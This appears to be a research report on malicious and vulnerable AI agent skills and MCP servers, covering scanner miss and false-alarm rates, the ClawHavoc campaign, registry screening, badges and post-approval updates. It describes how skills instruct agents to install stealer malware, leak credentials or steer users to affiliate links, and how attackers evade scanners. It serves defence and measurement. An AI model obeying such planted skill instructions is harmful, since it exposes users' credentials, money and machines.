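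Scanners missed attacks for three main reasons. Some attacks matched no rule. In other cases, the scanner found the malicious instruction but gave it a severity rating too low to block the skill. Sometimes a language model reviewing the initial findings dismissed a correct one as harmless or out of scope.

The last cause is that, by design, the language model in Cisco's scanner can add findings or raise their severity but can't delete what the fixed rules found, so the rules' false alarms stay in the report. SkillSpector has a second pass in which a language model keeps only the findings it confirms with enough confidence. This can remove false alarms, but it can also discard a real attack. Yang and colleagues got somewhat better results by rewriting skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found, which raised its average F1 score in eight of nine test settings.

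### How many skills are malicious

The practical meaning of these error rates depends on the base rate, the share of submitted skills that are malicious. The closest thing to a measurement of it comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Neither registry vetted skills, so the sample approximates what publishers submit before any check.

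They first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, using fixed rules for scripts and GPT-5.2 for written instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file access. Of these, 762 showed a warning sign, such as a fake key leaving the container. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged it to be. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection.

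A single publisher made 85 of the 157, using one template to impersonate different brands. Without that publisher the share would be about 0.07%, so the figure is sensitive to individual campaigns. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by the security firm Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub (about 12%) during a wave of attacks in early 2026.

Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound, and the true number might be much higher. They checked a 10% sample of the candidates they had not confirmed and judged that 4.9% were legitimate security tools, 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, and 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the test's 60 seconds. They call the last group "dormant triggers" in the main text but "dormant malware" in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the collection held roughly 3,850 more malicious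 skills and the base rate was about 4%. But a trigger that doesn't fire in a minute may also be harmless, such as a task set to run every Monday. The paper gives too little detail to tell which description is right.

The figure may also be too high. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious, which would put the base rate at about 0.1%. They reclassified 34 as benign and the rest as risky or of uncertain intent. The two registries had removed all 157 after a report from Liu and colleagues, who treat the removals as independent confirmation. Given the re-examination, the registries may have removed some of the skills only as a precaution.

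On the same data, the base rate for malicious skills could thus be anywhere from 0.1% to 4%. There is no confirmed figure for vulnerable skills. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found risky patterns in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, but a pattern match doesn't show that an outsider could exploit the skill. Figures for tool servers are just as indirect. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% contained high-risk operations that their descriptions didn't mention. Some of those omissions may be deceptive, but many are probably due to poor documentation.

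### What a flag means when harmful components are rare

Suppose a registry uses skill-vetter to check 10,000 skills, of which 16 (0.16%) are malicious. Suppose also that the error rates Yang and colleagues measured hold for these skills, and that only malicious skills count as harmful. The scanner catches about 15 of the malicious skills and also flags 629 (6.3%) of the 9,984 harmless ones. About 15 of the 644 flagged skills (2.3%) are therefore malicious. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each flagged skill, finding those 15 takes about 107 hours.

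The share of flags that are right is *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*), with *b*, *m* and *f* as in the earlier formula for the remaining risk. When *b* is tiny, there are so many harmless skills that even a small *f* can produce more false flags than correct ones. The following table applies the formula to three of the measured scanners, at the base rate Liu and colleagues confirmed and at the 4% rate that would apply if their "dormant" skills were malicious.

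| Scanner | Tested by | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Flags per 10,000 skills, base rate 0.16% | Flags that are right, base rate 0.16% | Flags that are right, base rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 7.0% | 6.3% | 644 | 2.3% | 38% |
| Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 4.9% | 17.8% | 1,792 | 0.8% | 18% |
| Cisco's scanner, no language model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 8.75% | 55% | 5,506 | 0.3% | 6% |

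All three scanners catch more than 90% of the malicious skills, but their usefulness differs widely because their false alarm rates differ. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, a scanner with skill-vetter's miss rate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.15% for half of its flags to be correct. Skill-vetter's actual rate was about forty times higher. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran Cisco's scanner on their own data, where at most 1.1% of its flags pointed to a confirmed malicious skill. The scanner flagged, for example, a routine Python function for text searches and ordinary commands that clear temporary files.

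ClawHub's records allow a rough comparison of the scanners. If the registry's own verdicts are right, 150 of VirusTotal's 5,225 flags (2.9%) fell on malicious skills, compared with 0.6% of static analysis flags and 0.04% of SkillSpector's. SkillSpector's findings are advice rather than accusations, but Yang and colleagues found that it recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills they collected.

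In the worked example, a flag still raises the chance that a skill is malicious about fourteenfold, from 0.16% to 2.3%. That justifies reviewing flagged skills first, but not assuming they are malicious. A flag on a bundle is weaker evidence because each skill in it adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless skill has a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, a harmless plugin with ten skills has a 48% chance of at least one. Holzbauer and colleagues saw this effect on Skills.sh, where scanners had flagged 19.29% of the skills but 45.89% of the repositories contained at least one flagged skill.

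Combining scanners doesn't remove the problem. A registry could reduce false alarms by acting only when two scanners agree. But based on ClawHub's verdicts, a rule that required both VirusTotal and SkillSpector to flag a skill would have caught at most 14 of the 206 malicious skills. A rule that required only one flag from any scanner would have caught 156 of them, but it would have flagged 35,600 skills.

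A cheap second check on the flagged skills looks more promising. Reading the surrounding repository cost Holzbauer and colleagues about one US cent per skill and cleared more than 99% of the flags they checked this way. They could not test whether this also clears real attacks, because their sample contained no confirmed malicious skills.

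## Harmful skills that stayed available after screening

In 2026, attackers published malware on ClawHub while OpenClaw was adding checks to the registry. The attackers could read the verdict on each skill's page, change their method and publish again, whereas a test collection of skills stays fixed.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. A researcher, Oren Yomtov, worked on the audit with an AI agent and checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

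The ClawHavoc skills had plausible names and professional-looking documentation. About a third posed as cryptocurrency tools, and others offered YouTube summaries, stock prices or access to Google Workspace. The documentation for all of them told users to install another program first. On Windows, this program recorded the user's keystrokes and came in a password-locked archive, which antivirus scanners cannot open. On a Mac, users had to paste a command into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer. This program copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents, and criminals can buy it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

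The other six skills used different methods. Two were working search tools for the prediction market Polymarket, but a line hidden in their code gave an attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) describes 314 malicious skills from a single ClawHub account. The Windows and Mac programs it analyses have the same digital fingerprints as two on Koi's list, so the two companies were probably counting many of the same skills. No antivirus engine flagged the example skill VirusTotal examined, because the skill itself contained almost no code. Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model tool, flagged it because its instructions required users to download and run software from an untrusted source.

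On 16 February Koi raised its count to 824 malicious skills. ClawHub had by then grown to more than 10,700 skills.

### New layers of screening

*OpenClaw Skill Marketplace Emerges as Active Malware Vector* (Gooding, 2026) reports that OpenClaw announced VirusTotal scanning on 7 February. OpenClaw warned that harmful instructions in ordinary language could still get through, and attackers used this gap almost immediately.

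OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills from two accounts that appeared around the time of the announcement. Their files had no malicious code, but they contained instructions to install a program called OpenClawCLI and linked to a polished website. The website delivered malware from a server that ClawHavoc had also used. The skills passed VirusTotal's scan, even though Code Insight had flagged a very similar instruction a week earlier. The earlier skill had sent users to a GitHub download and a text-sharing site, which may have seemed more suspicious than a professional-looking website.

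OpenClaw was also running its own automated review by 10 February. A ClawHub verdict from that date rated a skill called Moltcops benign with medium confidence, with the caveat that the reviewing model could not fully verify what the bundled script would do. OpenClaw later described the first version of this review as an AI agent that looked for known types of agent risk. OpenClaw says the agent caught "real bad actors" but gives no numbers.

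On 1 June, OpenClaw added NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner and began attaching a "Skill Card" to every published skill. The card lists the skill's publisher, source, abilities and review findings. OpenClaw says it verifies this information itself instead of copying the publisher's claims.

The scanners have changed again since then. In July, OpenClaw's documentation still included VirusTotal's results as background evidence for the final review. By late November, it listed SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and ClawScan as the three parts of an audit. The evidence from the spring therefore covers VirusTotal and an earlier ClawScan, and the current combination may do better or worse.

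### Five skills that got through

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks. It found five malicious skills that users could still download.

| Skill | What it claimed to be | What it did | Verdict on ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai-tradingview-assistant-for-macos | Assistant for users of the charting service TradingView | Led the agent to install a program that steals data from Macs | Pass |
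| tradingview-ai-indicator-assistant | The same | The same | None, according to the article's text; a screenshot shows "Review" |
| omnicogg | Connection to services such as Reddit and Spotify | Installed Atomic Stealer | Clean from VirusTotal; ClawScan "in review" in the text, "Pass" in a screenshot |
| money-radar | Adviser on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges | Steered users to products that earned the publisher a commission | Not stated; passed the detection tools |
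| letssendit | Group launch of a cryptocurrency token | Pooled users' money in a scheme that favoured its operator | Not stated; passed the detection tools |

The two TradingView skills are the strongest evidence against relying on screening, because they used an old method. A section on prerequisites sent the agent to a text-sharing site that held a disguised command for it to run. More than 300 ClawHavoc skills had used the same pattern in February, and Koi, Trend Micro and VirusTotal had all described the campaign publicly. In May the attacker used a different server and different malware but kept the bait, and one of the skills still received a "Pass". The other had no verdict. Its audit may not have finished, since the account published both skills on 17 May, but users could already download it. ClawHub now hides new releases until the checks finish, which should close that gap.

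Money-radar offered financial advice to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time a user called it, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and told the agent to always use the links on that list, which credited the publisher with each referral. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time. Users received what looked like independent advice from their own agent, but the publisher had chosen the options and had a financial interest in them.

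Letssendit led agents to send cryptocurrency to its operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and then launch it to the public. Outside buyers might take the agents' coordinated activity for real demand and push up the price, letting the operator sell at a profit. Unit 42 describes the scheme but does not report how much money anyone lost.

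Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined or how many people installed the five it reported, so readers can't work out a miss rate from the study. Its parent company sells protection against malicious skills and lists Koi's software among its products, so Unit 42 has a commercial interest in the finding and isn't fully independent of Koi. But the cases look solid. Unit 42 published the skills' digital fingerprints, and OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

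### Why screening missed them

In most of these cases, the harmful content was outside the listing. A scanner that reads only the submitted files can detect a link but can't check the content behind it, which can also change after approval. VirusTotal advised registries to flag any skill that includes instructions for users to run software from elsewhere.

How well this advice works depends on how narrowly a registry applies it. In the snapshot of 67,453 skills from the end of May, Koc and colleagues report that static analysis found untrusted installation sources in 250. At ten minutes each, a person could read them in about a week. But roughly 17,800 skills (26.4%) mention installing dependencies or similar operations, and most of these are probably ordinary. A rule broad enough to catch a well-disguised link would therefore also flag many harmless skills.

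Omnicogg's harmful content was in the listing itself, in a file that held a short malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip files above a size limit, so they give no warnings about them. If the registry treats the absence of warnings as a clean result, an attacker can get a malicious file through screening by making it too large to scan.

A registry can instead hold any skill whose scan is incomplete, but this can also delay harmless skills. Yang and colleagues found that some scanners raised false alarms on harmless skills because they treated an incomplete inspection as a sign of malice. Holding skills with oversized text files should affect few harmless ones. The bundled files in Koc and colleagues' dataset average less than 5 kilobytes, so a 22-megabyte README is unusual enough to justify a person's attention. ClawHub has since adopted a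 similar rule for compiled Python files, which its version of Tencent's scanner cannot inspect. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem.

Biased advice and financial schemes are harder to detect, because every file and command can look normal. A skill that advises on financial products has an obvious reason to download a list of them, so money-radar could pass ClawScan's coherence test. A reviewer would have to ask who earns money from the recommendations and whether the skill tells the user. Unit 42 says the website behind money-radar had already appeared in campaigns that trick people into pasting harmful commands, so checking every address in a skill against lists of known bad sites might have raised an alarm.

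Some of letssendit's intended victims had never installed the skill. ClawHub does sometimes block components that harm people other than the installer. Koc and colleagues describe a browser-automation skill that openly promoted ways around websites' defences against bots, and ClawScan rated it malicious even though the installer was not necessarily a victim. Assessing letssendit, however, required a judgement about market manipulation, which is very different from what malware scanners do.

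Scanners also miss some attacks in the laboratory, as the tests by Yang and colleagues showed.

### Known malware that stayed up

JFrog, another security company, publicly reported in March 2026 that the omnicogg skill was malicious. According to Unit 42, users could still download it in mid-May. By then, ClawHub could have dealt with it without better detection, by acting on JFrog's report.

Unit 42 doesn't explain the delay. JFrog may not have reported the skill to ClawHub directly, or a report may have been lost. OpenClaw had promised to rescan every active skill each day, but daily scans would not have helped here, because a scanner that skips a file for its size will skip it again the next day. Rescanning can catch a skill when the scanner has been updated to recognize more threats or the skill has changed. Catching omnicogg called for a person or system that follows published security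 research and checks it against the registry's listings.

A skill can also remain available after the registry has removed it. OpenSourceMalware found that OpenClaw kept a public copy of the registry on GitHub and did not delete skills from that copy when it took them off ClawHub. People who cloned the copy could receive malware that OpenClaw had already identified. OpenSourceMalware had raised the problem with OpenClaw several times by February, without result.

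Removing a harmful skill from a registry does not clean machines that it has already infected. Some of the early malicious skills posed as automatic updaters and set up a scheduled task that kept the attacker's connection alive after the user deleted the skill. A company that relies on a registry to remove harmful components still has to find out about each removal and clean up its own machines.

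### Whether screening lowered the share of malicious skills

The published counts appear to show a dramatic improvement.

| Date in 2026 | Who judged the skills | Malicious | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Koi | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | More than 10,700 | About 7.7% |
| 31 May | ClawHub's automated review | 206 | 67,453 | 0.3% |

The share falls by a factor of about 40 from the first row to the last, but Koi and ClawHub counted different things. Koi counted malicious skills that were available before VirusTotal scanning began. ClawHub's 206 are the skills its own review caught, and its policy is to block such skills from download. Any harmful skill the review missed is among the others, most likely those rated clean. If the review got worse at spotting malware, ClawHub's count of malicious skills would fall.

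The definitions also differ, and Koi might not have counted the browser-automation skill, which is among the 206. A person checked each of Koi's findings, whereas a language model issued nearly all of ClawHub's verdicts. ClawHub also rated more than a third of the skills suspicious, and some of those may be malicious too. Koc and colleagues decline to estimate how common malicious skills are, and they ask others not to treat the verdicts as established fact.

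The ClawHub snapshot also covers only skills that were public on 31 May, so it leaves out those OpenClaw had already deleted. These deletions benefit users, but they make the snapshot a poor guide to how much malware publishers were still submitting.

The biggest difficulty is that one campaign accounts for almost all of February's figure. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, slightly lower than the share in May. The drop could mean that screening stopped ClawHavoc, that its operators moved on, or that honest publishers outnumbered them as the registry grew. The registry's growth certainly played a part. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell by about a third because the registry nearly quadrupled.

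Duplicates also distort these counts. One collection that Yang and colleagues used contained 703 malicious skills from real registries. Removing copies left 193, of which they confirmed 148 as malicious. An attacker who uploads the same skill hundreds of times can therefore change the total more than a change in screening would.

Screening probably did some good. VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious, and without scanning, users could presumably have downloaded many of them. Attackers also moved their malware from the skill files to outside websites, which they probably wouldn't have done if the old method still worked as well. How far the share of harmful skills fell is unknown. To measure this, the same reviewers would have to apply the same definition to random samples of the skills available for download before and after each change, including skills that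 had passed screening. Koc and colleagues suggest having people label part of their dataset, but they describe this as "a direction rather than a commitment".

All of these cases come from ClawHub, so they can't show how often harmful components get past review at registries run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. ClawHub may look worse than others partly because it is easier to study. It hosts the files, shows its verdicts and has released its scan data, so outsiders can compare a verdict with the contents. A similar failure would be much harder for outsiders to detect in remote tool servers, whose code stays with the publisher.

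Older catalogues run by large companies have had related problems. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found that vetting was weak and that publishers could change a skill's behaviour after approval. They also cite research on browser marketplaces, which found that many rule-breaking extensions resembled ones reviewers had already examined and stayed available after they were discovered.

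## Whether verified badges, human review and popularity predict safety

Users often choose components based on simpler signs than a scan report, such as a verified badge, a high star count, or knowing that a person reviewed the listing. Such a sign is useful only if harmless components carry it more often than harmful ones. For tool servers, the evidence comes from counting flaws in servers with and without badges. The best evidence on review by store staff is older and comes from researchers who submitted rule-breaking apps to voice assistant stores.

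### Badges and flaws in tool servers

The largest comparison is *Stars Don't Save You* (2026) by TrendAI, a security business of Trend Micro. Between November 2025 and March 2026, TrendAI researchers collected directory information on 9,695 MCP servers from GitHub and three MCP directories (Glama, Lobehub and PulseMCP). They matched this with flaws they had already found in the servers' source code.

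They found problems in 5,832 servers but set aside 3,573 whose only problem was missing authentication, meaning that the server doesn't check who is sending it requests. The remaining 2,259 servers, 23% of the total, had 4,982 issues. Missing authentication accounted for 2,054 of these, always alongside another problem. The next most common were access to arbitrary files (880), denial of service (490) and command injection (476).

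Verified servers had slightly fewer issues on average than unverified ones, but TrendAI saw no significant difference between the groups. The averages also changed little with the number of GitHub stars or commits, except that repositories with no commits had the most issues. This is probably because many of them are copies that inherited the original's flaws.

TrendAI shows these comparisons only as charts, and it treats all badges as one group. Some directories award a badge after inspecting the code, while others look at stars and visitor numbers or confirm who owns the server. Proof of ownership has no obvious connection to code quality, so averaging all the badges could hide a more careful one that does predict safety. The three MCP directories listed at most 1,960 of the servers, so no more than a fifth of the sample could have had a badge, unless TrendAI counted some mark from GitHub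 itself.

A bigger problem is that the flaw data came mostly from language models. In *Hunt Them All*, the TrendAI study that supplied the data, Oliveira and Fiser had an AI agent search about 19,000 repositories. The agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. Oliveira and Fiser gave a random sample of 2,287 to another model, which kept 438. They read all 438 themselves and judged 93 exploitable, about 4% of the sample. From this they estimated that 3.1% to 8.6% of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw, far less than the 23% in the later study. Even that estimate is loose, because they applied a share of findings to a count of repositories.

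False alarms on this scale could hide a real difference between verified and unverified servers. The 4,982 issues average 0.51 per server. If only 4% of them are exploitable, those account for about 0.02 of that average, so verified servers could have no exploitable flaws and still average 0.49 issues.

The study also provides little evidence about malicious servers. TrendAI classed only 185 of the 4,982 issues as malicious behaviour, all of them prompt injections, so a badge that kept out every attacker but did nothing about careless programming would have produced much the same result. TrendAI's detailed cases don't suggest that badges attract the worst servers, either. No directory had verified any of the three providers TrendAI profiles, including a developer of cryptocurrency tools with 13 affected servers.

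TrendAI sells protection for AI deployments, so it benefits if companies distrust badges. Its advice to review third-party code before using it is still sensible, since there is no evidence in the data that code with a typical directory badge is better.

### Popularity

Many people have noticed a server with a high star count, but probably few of them have read its code. TrendAI found one server with more than 100 stars whose tools passed their input to Python's eval function, which runs whatever code it receives. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular server can also use it against more people.

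Attackers can also fake popularity. Li and colleagues report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their skills' download counts and ratings so that the skills ranked above genuine alternatives. A company that installed only popular skills would have been more exposed than one that ignored the rankings.

Popularity may have even more influence where the platform chooses the component. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues studied 90,194 Alexa apps, many of which shared a spoken name with another app. When a user asked for a shared name, Alexa chose which app to open. Across 50 pairs of apps with the same name, the odds that Alexa would choose an app were 16 times higher if it had more ratings than the other.

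Buying ratings may not be enough to get Alexa to pick an attacker's app. The researchers recruited 12 volunteers to rate a test app that Alexa had passed over, and Alexa still didn't switch to it. Users can easily rate an app once Alexa has picked it, so high ratings may be a result of Alexa's choice.

### Measuring a reviewer with prepared submissions

Harmful components found in a registry show that its review missed them, but not how often it misses. In *MalSkills* (2026), researchers scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries and confirmed 400 malicious ones by hand. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that claim to screen for security: ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory. Those three registries' combined miss rate would be 50% if they had rejected another 262 malicious skills, but about 1% if they had rejected 26,000. Outsiders can't tell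 which is closer because they don't see the rejections.

A complete search of a registry also doesn't show how often the marketplace's own vetting misses unsafe skills. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) covers every skill on ClawHub, includes a manual review of the flagged cases and measures what the study's own screening missed, but ClawHub's miss rate remains unknown.

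Malicious components are rare, which makes it hard to compare the safety of badged and unbadged ones. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 hidden malicious skills among 134,934 from three marketplaces, or 0.06%. If a tenth of all these skills had a badge that was unrelated to safety, about eight of the 82 malicious ones would have it. If badged skills were half as likely to be malicious, about four would. But a badge unrelated to safety would also appear on four or fewer about 8% of the time, so even a collection this large could not clearly distinguish a useful badge from a useless one.

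Researchers can avoid these problems by writing harmful test items and submitting them for review. Because they know which items are harmful, they can calculate the miss rate as the share of harmful items approved. If they also submit harmless items, the share rejected is the false alarm rate. The results apply only to the kinds of harm tested, and an item written by a researcher may be easier or harder to catch than a real attack.

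### Amazon's and Google's certification of voice apps

In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested the certification that Amazon and Google required before publishing third-party voice apps for Alexa and Google Assistant. Between April 2019 and July 2020, they submitted 615 apps, each of which deliberately broke one of 55 content or privacy rules. Some contained advertising or hate speech, and others asked children for personal information.

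| Store and category | Submitted | Eventually approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 | 100% |
| Alexa, children | 119 | 119 | 100% |
| Google Assistant, general | 201 | 104 | 52% |
| Google Assistant, children | 180 | 44 | 24% |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 Alexa apps (82%) on the first attempt. It rejected 32 over privacy rules and nine over interface problems. The researchers then changed the 41 rejected apps so that the offending reply appeared only after a user had opened the app several times. Of these, 38 passed on the second attempt and the other three later. Amazon's review therefore missed 82% of the apps on a single submission and 100% after repeated attempts. The second figure matters more to users where a rejected publisher can resubmit for free.

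Google's overall miss rate was 39%, and it approved fewer than half as many of the apps for children as of the others. The test design may explain part of Google's lead over Amazon. For ethical reasons, the researchers had added a spoken warning to the most harmful apps that the content was there for testing. Amazon never objected to the warnings, but Google rejected some of these apps because they looked like unfinished tests, so it might have approved more without the warnings.

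The decisions were also inconsistent. Amazon twice rejected an app containing hate speech, giving a different reason each time, then approved the same content on the third attempt. In another test, the researchers submitted 20 apps from one account within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved them all that day. Reviewers usually tried fewer than three replies per app, and Amazon relied heavily on a form where developers described their own app's behaviour.

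Neither company disclosed whether people or software made the decisions. Lentzsch and colleagues opened developer accounts and got apps published as "Microsoft", "Samsung", "Ring" and "Withings", but Amazon refused "Philips" as a possible trademark infringement. They think employees check at least the publishers' names by hand, and that one of them noticed the problem. They don't give a miss rate, and they found little malicious copying of app names in the store. ClawHub's unenforced rule on official scopes led to a similar result five years later.

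These studies are the best measurements of store review that bear on agent registries, but they are old and cover voice apps rather than agent tools. Most of the violations were things like unsuitable content, not malware, and Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had since added checks. Voice apps most closely resemble remote tool servers, because a voice app's code also ran on its developer's server, where reviewers had no access to it.

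Alexa and Google users expected better vetting than they got. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 203 people and found that 71% of the Alexa users and 90% of the Google users definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. More than 90% of each group expected the company to reject malicious apps before publication.

### Prepared submissions to agent registries

Two groups have submitted prepared items to agent registries since 2025, but neither test gives a usable estimate of how often review misses malicious items. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (2026), 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test server. OX sells software security products, and one server per registry tells us little about how consistent any of them is. More importantly, OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that the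 nine accepted the server "with no review", so the test shows how many registries had no reviewer. This fits the findings of Li and Gao (2025), who attributed several ways of hijacking servers to the lack of vetted submission.

The other test concerned skills that give slanted advice. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Finger on the Scale*, altered a shopping skill so that the agent chose a particular sports brand in 81% of cases, 44 percentage points more than with the original. The agent still answered in the right format and picked from the list of products it had received. Most of the scanners they ran did not flag the altered skills.

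They also submitted six skills to ClawHub, Tencent's SkillHub and a registry called vskill. Two were clean, two subtly manipulated and two openly manipulated. This is a better design than OX's, because the clean skills show whether a registry rejects everything. But a registry that rejected both subtly manipulated skills could still have a miss rate as high as 78% for skills of that kind, at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 5% at the same confidence level, a registry would have to catch 59 harmful submissions without missing any.

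A test of that size is harder to run safely on agent registries than it was on voice stores. Cheng and colleagues removed the offending content as soon as an app passed review, but a few members of the public had still enabled their apps. A single installation of a harmful skill before removal could do real damage. Registry operators could avoid this by putting test items through their own review and stopping them just before publication. They would also have the records to publish the share of test items that review missed.

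### Adverse selection in web trust seals

Edelman (2009) argued in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that a badge can be worse than uninformative, a possibility the studies so far leave out. A website with a bad reputation, or none, has more to gain from a seal of approval than one that customers already trust. If the certifier barely checks applicants, untrustworthy sites will apply more often and pass almost as easily, so a visitor who sees the seal should trust the site less. Economists call this adverse selection.

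Using Bayes' rule, Edelman stated that a seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones, that is, if *P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy). Equivalently, sites with the seal must be more likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

He applied the second test to about half a million popular websites in January 2006, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically tested sites for spam, spyware and other problems. Of 924 sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of privacy seals, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The gap remained after he controlled for traffic and type of site, and also among sites that offered downloads or collected email addresses.

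BBBOnLine, a rival seal, did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites among 287 (1.0%). It charged similar fees, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999, so the fee doesn't explain the difference. Edelman's industry sources credited BBBOnLine's detailed evaluation of applicants, who also had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. TRUSTe mostly let applicants assess themselves. However, with only three bad sites, BBBOnLine's better result could easily be chance, and the association between its seal and trustworthiness turned negative, though not significantly, when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or email forms. Careful evaluation was also slow. BBBOnLine built up a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

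Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Replying to an earlier version of his findings, TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of his four named examples had never held a seal and had appeared on its customer list by mistake. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because a measure that is too harsh on all sites would not by itself make certified sites look worse than the rest. SiteAdvisor also measured behaviour that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as bundled adware, so the result shows that the seal misled visitors about safety in general, not that TRUSTe broke its own rules. TRUSTe later faced a US legal case over its seals.

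### Registries that list for free

Most agent registries let publishers list for free, which changes Edelman's argument in two ways. The operator earns no fee from approving a doubtful applicant, though it may still want a large catalogue. Free listing also gives harmless publishers less reason to stay away, which should make the applicants more like publishers in general.

Under Edelman's condition, approval is a good sign as long as *r* is below (1 − *f*) / *m*, where *r* is how many times as often harmful publishers apply as harmless ones, *f* is the review's false alarm rate and *m* is its miss rate. Assuming a 5% false alarm rate, approval under Google's measured 39% miss rate would become a bad sign if harmful publishers applied more than about 2.4 times as often as harmless ones. With Amazon's 82% miss rate, they would only have to apply about 16% more often. If a review approves everyone,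 approval is a bad sign whenever harmful publishers apply more often than harmless ones.

Free listing also lets attackers apply many times. During ClawHavoc, a publisher on ClawHub needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. Li and colleagues cite at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, 677 of them from one account. A legitimate publisher has no reason to submit hundreds of near-identical skills, so *r* could be very high if it counts submissions. A fee or a limit per account would reduce *r*, and Google's limit of 12 projects per developer account may have had this effect on its voice store.

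The adverse selection argument applies less to marks that publishers don't request. ClawHub audits every skill, so publishers don't apply for its "Pass" label. They don't apply for Anthropic's "Verified" label either, although an attacker could still try to look useful enough for Anthropic to pick. Adverse selection is most likely where a badge is optional and easy to get, as when a directory marks a server as verified once someone proves ownership of it.

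Adverse selection requires publishers to know that their software is harmful. Attackers know this, so they have a reason to seek a badge that makes users less suspicious. Careless programmers don't know about their flaws, so they want a badge no more than careful ones do. TrendAI's finding that verified and unverified servers have similar numbers of flaws is therefore compatible with either strong adverse selection among malicious publishers or none.

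## How components change after approval

Even a correct registry verdict describes only what the reviewer examined on one day, and a company may use the component for months afterward. In that time the publisher can release new versions, rewrite a web page that the component reads, or give up the repository the listing points to, and the listing can still keep its approval badge.

### Updates that install themselves

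Many agents start a local MCP server through a package runner, a program that downloads and launches a package from one line of configuration. If that line names the package without a version, the runner may fetch the newest release each time the agent starts. Aguara Watch, a project that scans agent registries, counted 502 MCP server configurations without a version across the seven registries it monitors. Those registries hold more than 42,000 tools, but that total includes skills, so it can't be used to work out what share of MCP servers have this problem.

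Skills are less exposed to changes after approval. Most are static files that someone has to update by hand, according to the security company Noma Security, cited in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). A skill inside a plugin can lose this protection, because some agents update plugins automatically. By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from Anthropic's official marketplaces but not from third-party ones. It checks for new versions within about ten minutes of the start of a session and loads them at the next launch, or earlier if the user reloads. A company that keeps the default relies on Anthropic's checks of every update as well as of the first version.

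In the postmark-mcp case of 2025, an update made an email package malicious. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that users downloaded the package about 1,500 times a week. Koi found that from version 1.0.16 onwards it copied every email, including invoices and internal memos. Earlier versions did only what users expected, so a reviewer would have been right to approve them, but that approval would not have covered the update. Users who had pinned one of those versions would have kept the harmless code. Requiring proof of the publisher's identity at admission might still have exposed the package before any email leaked, because it impersonated a genuine email tool.

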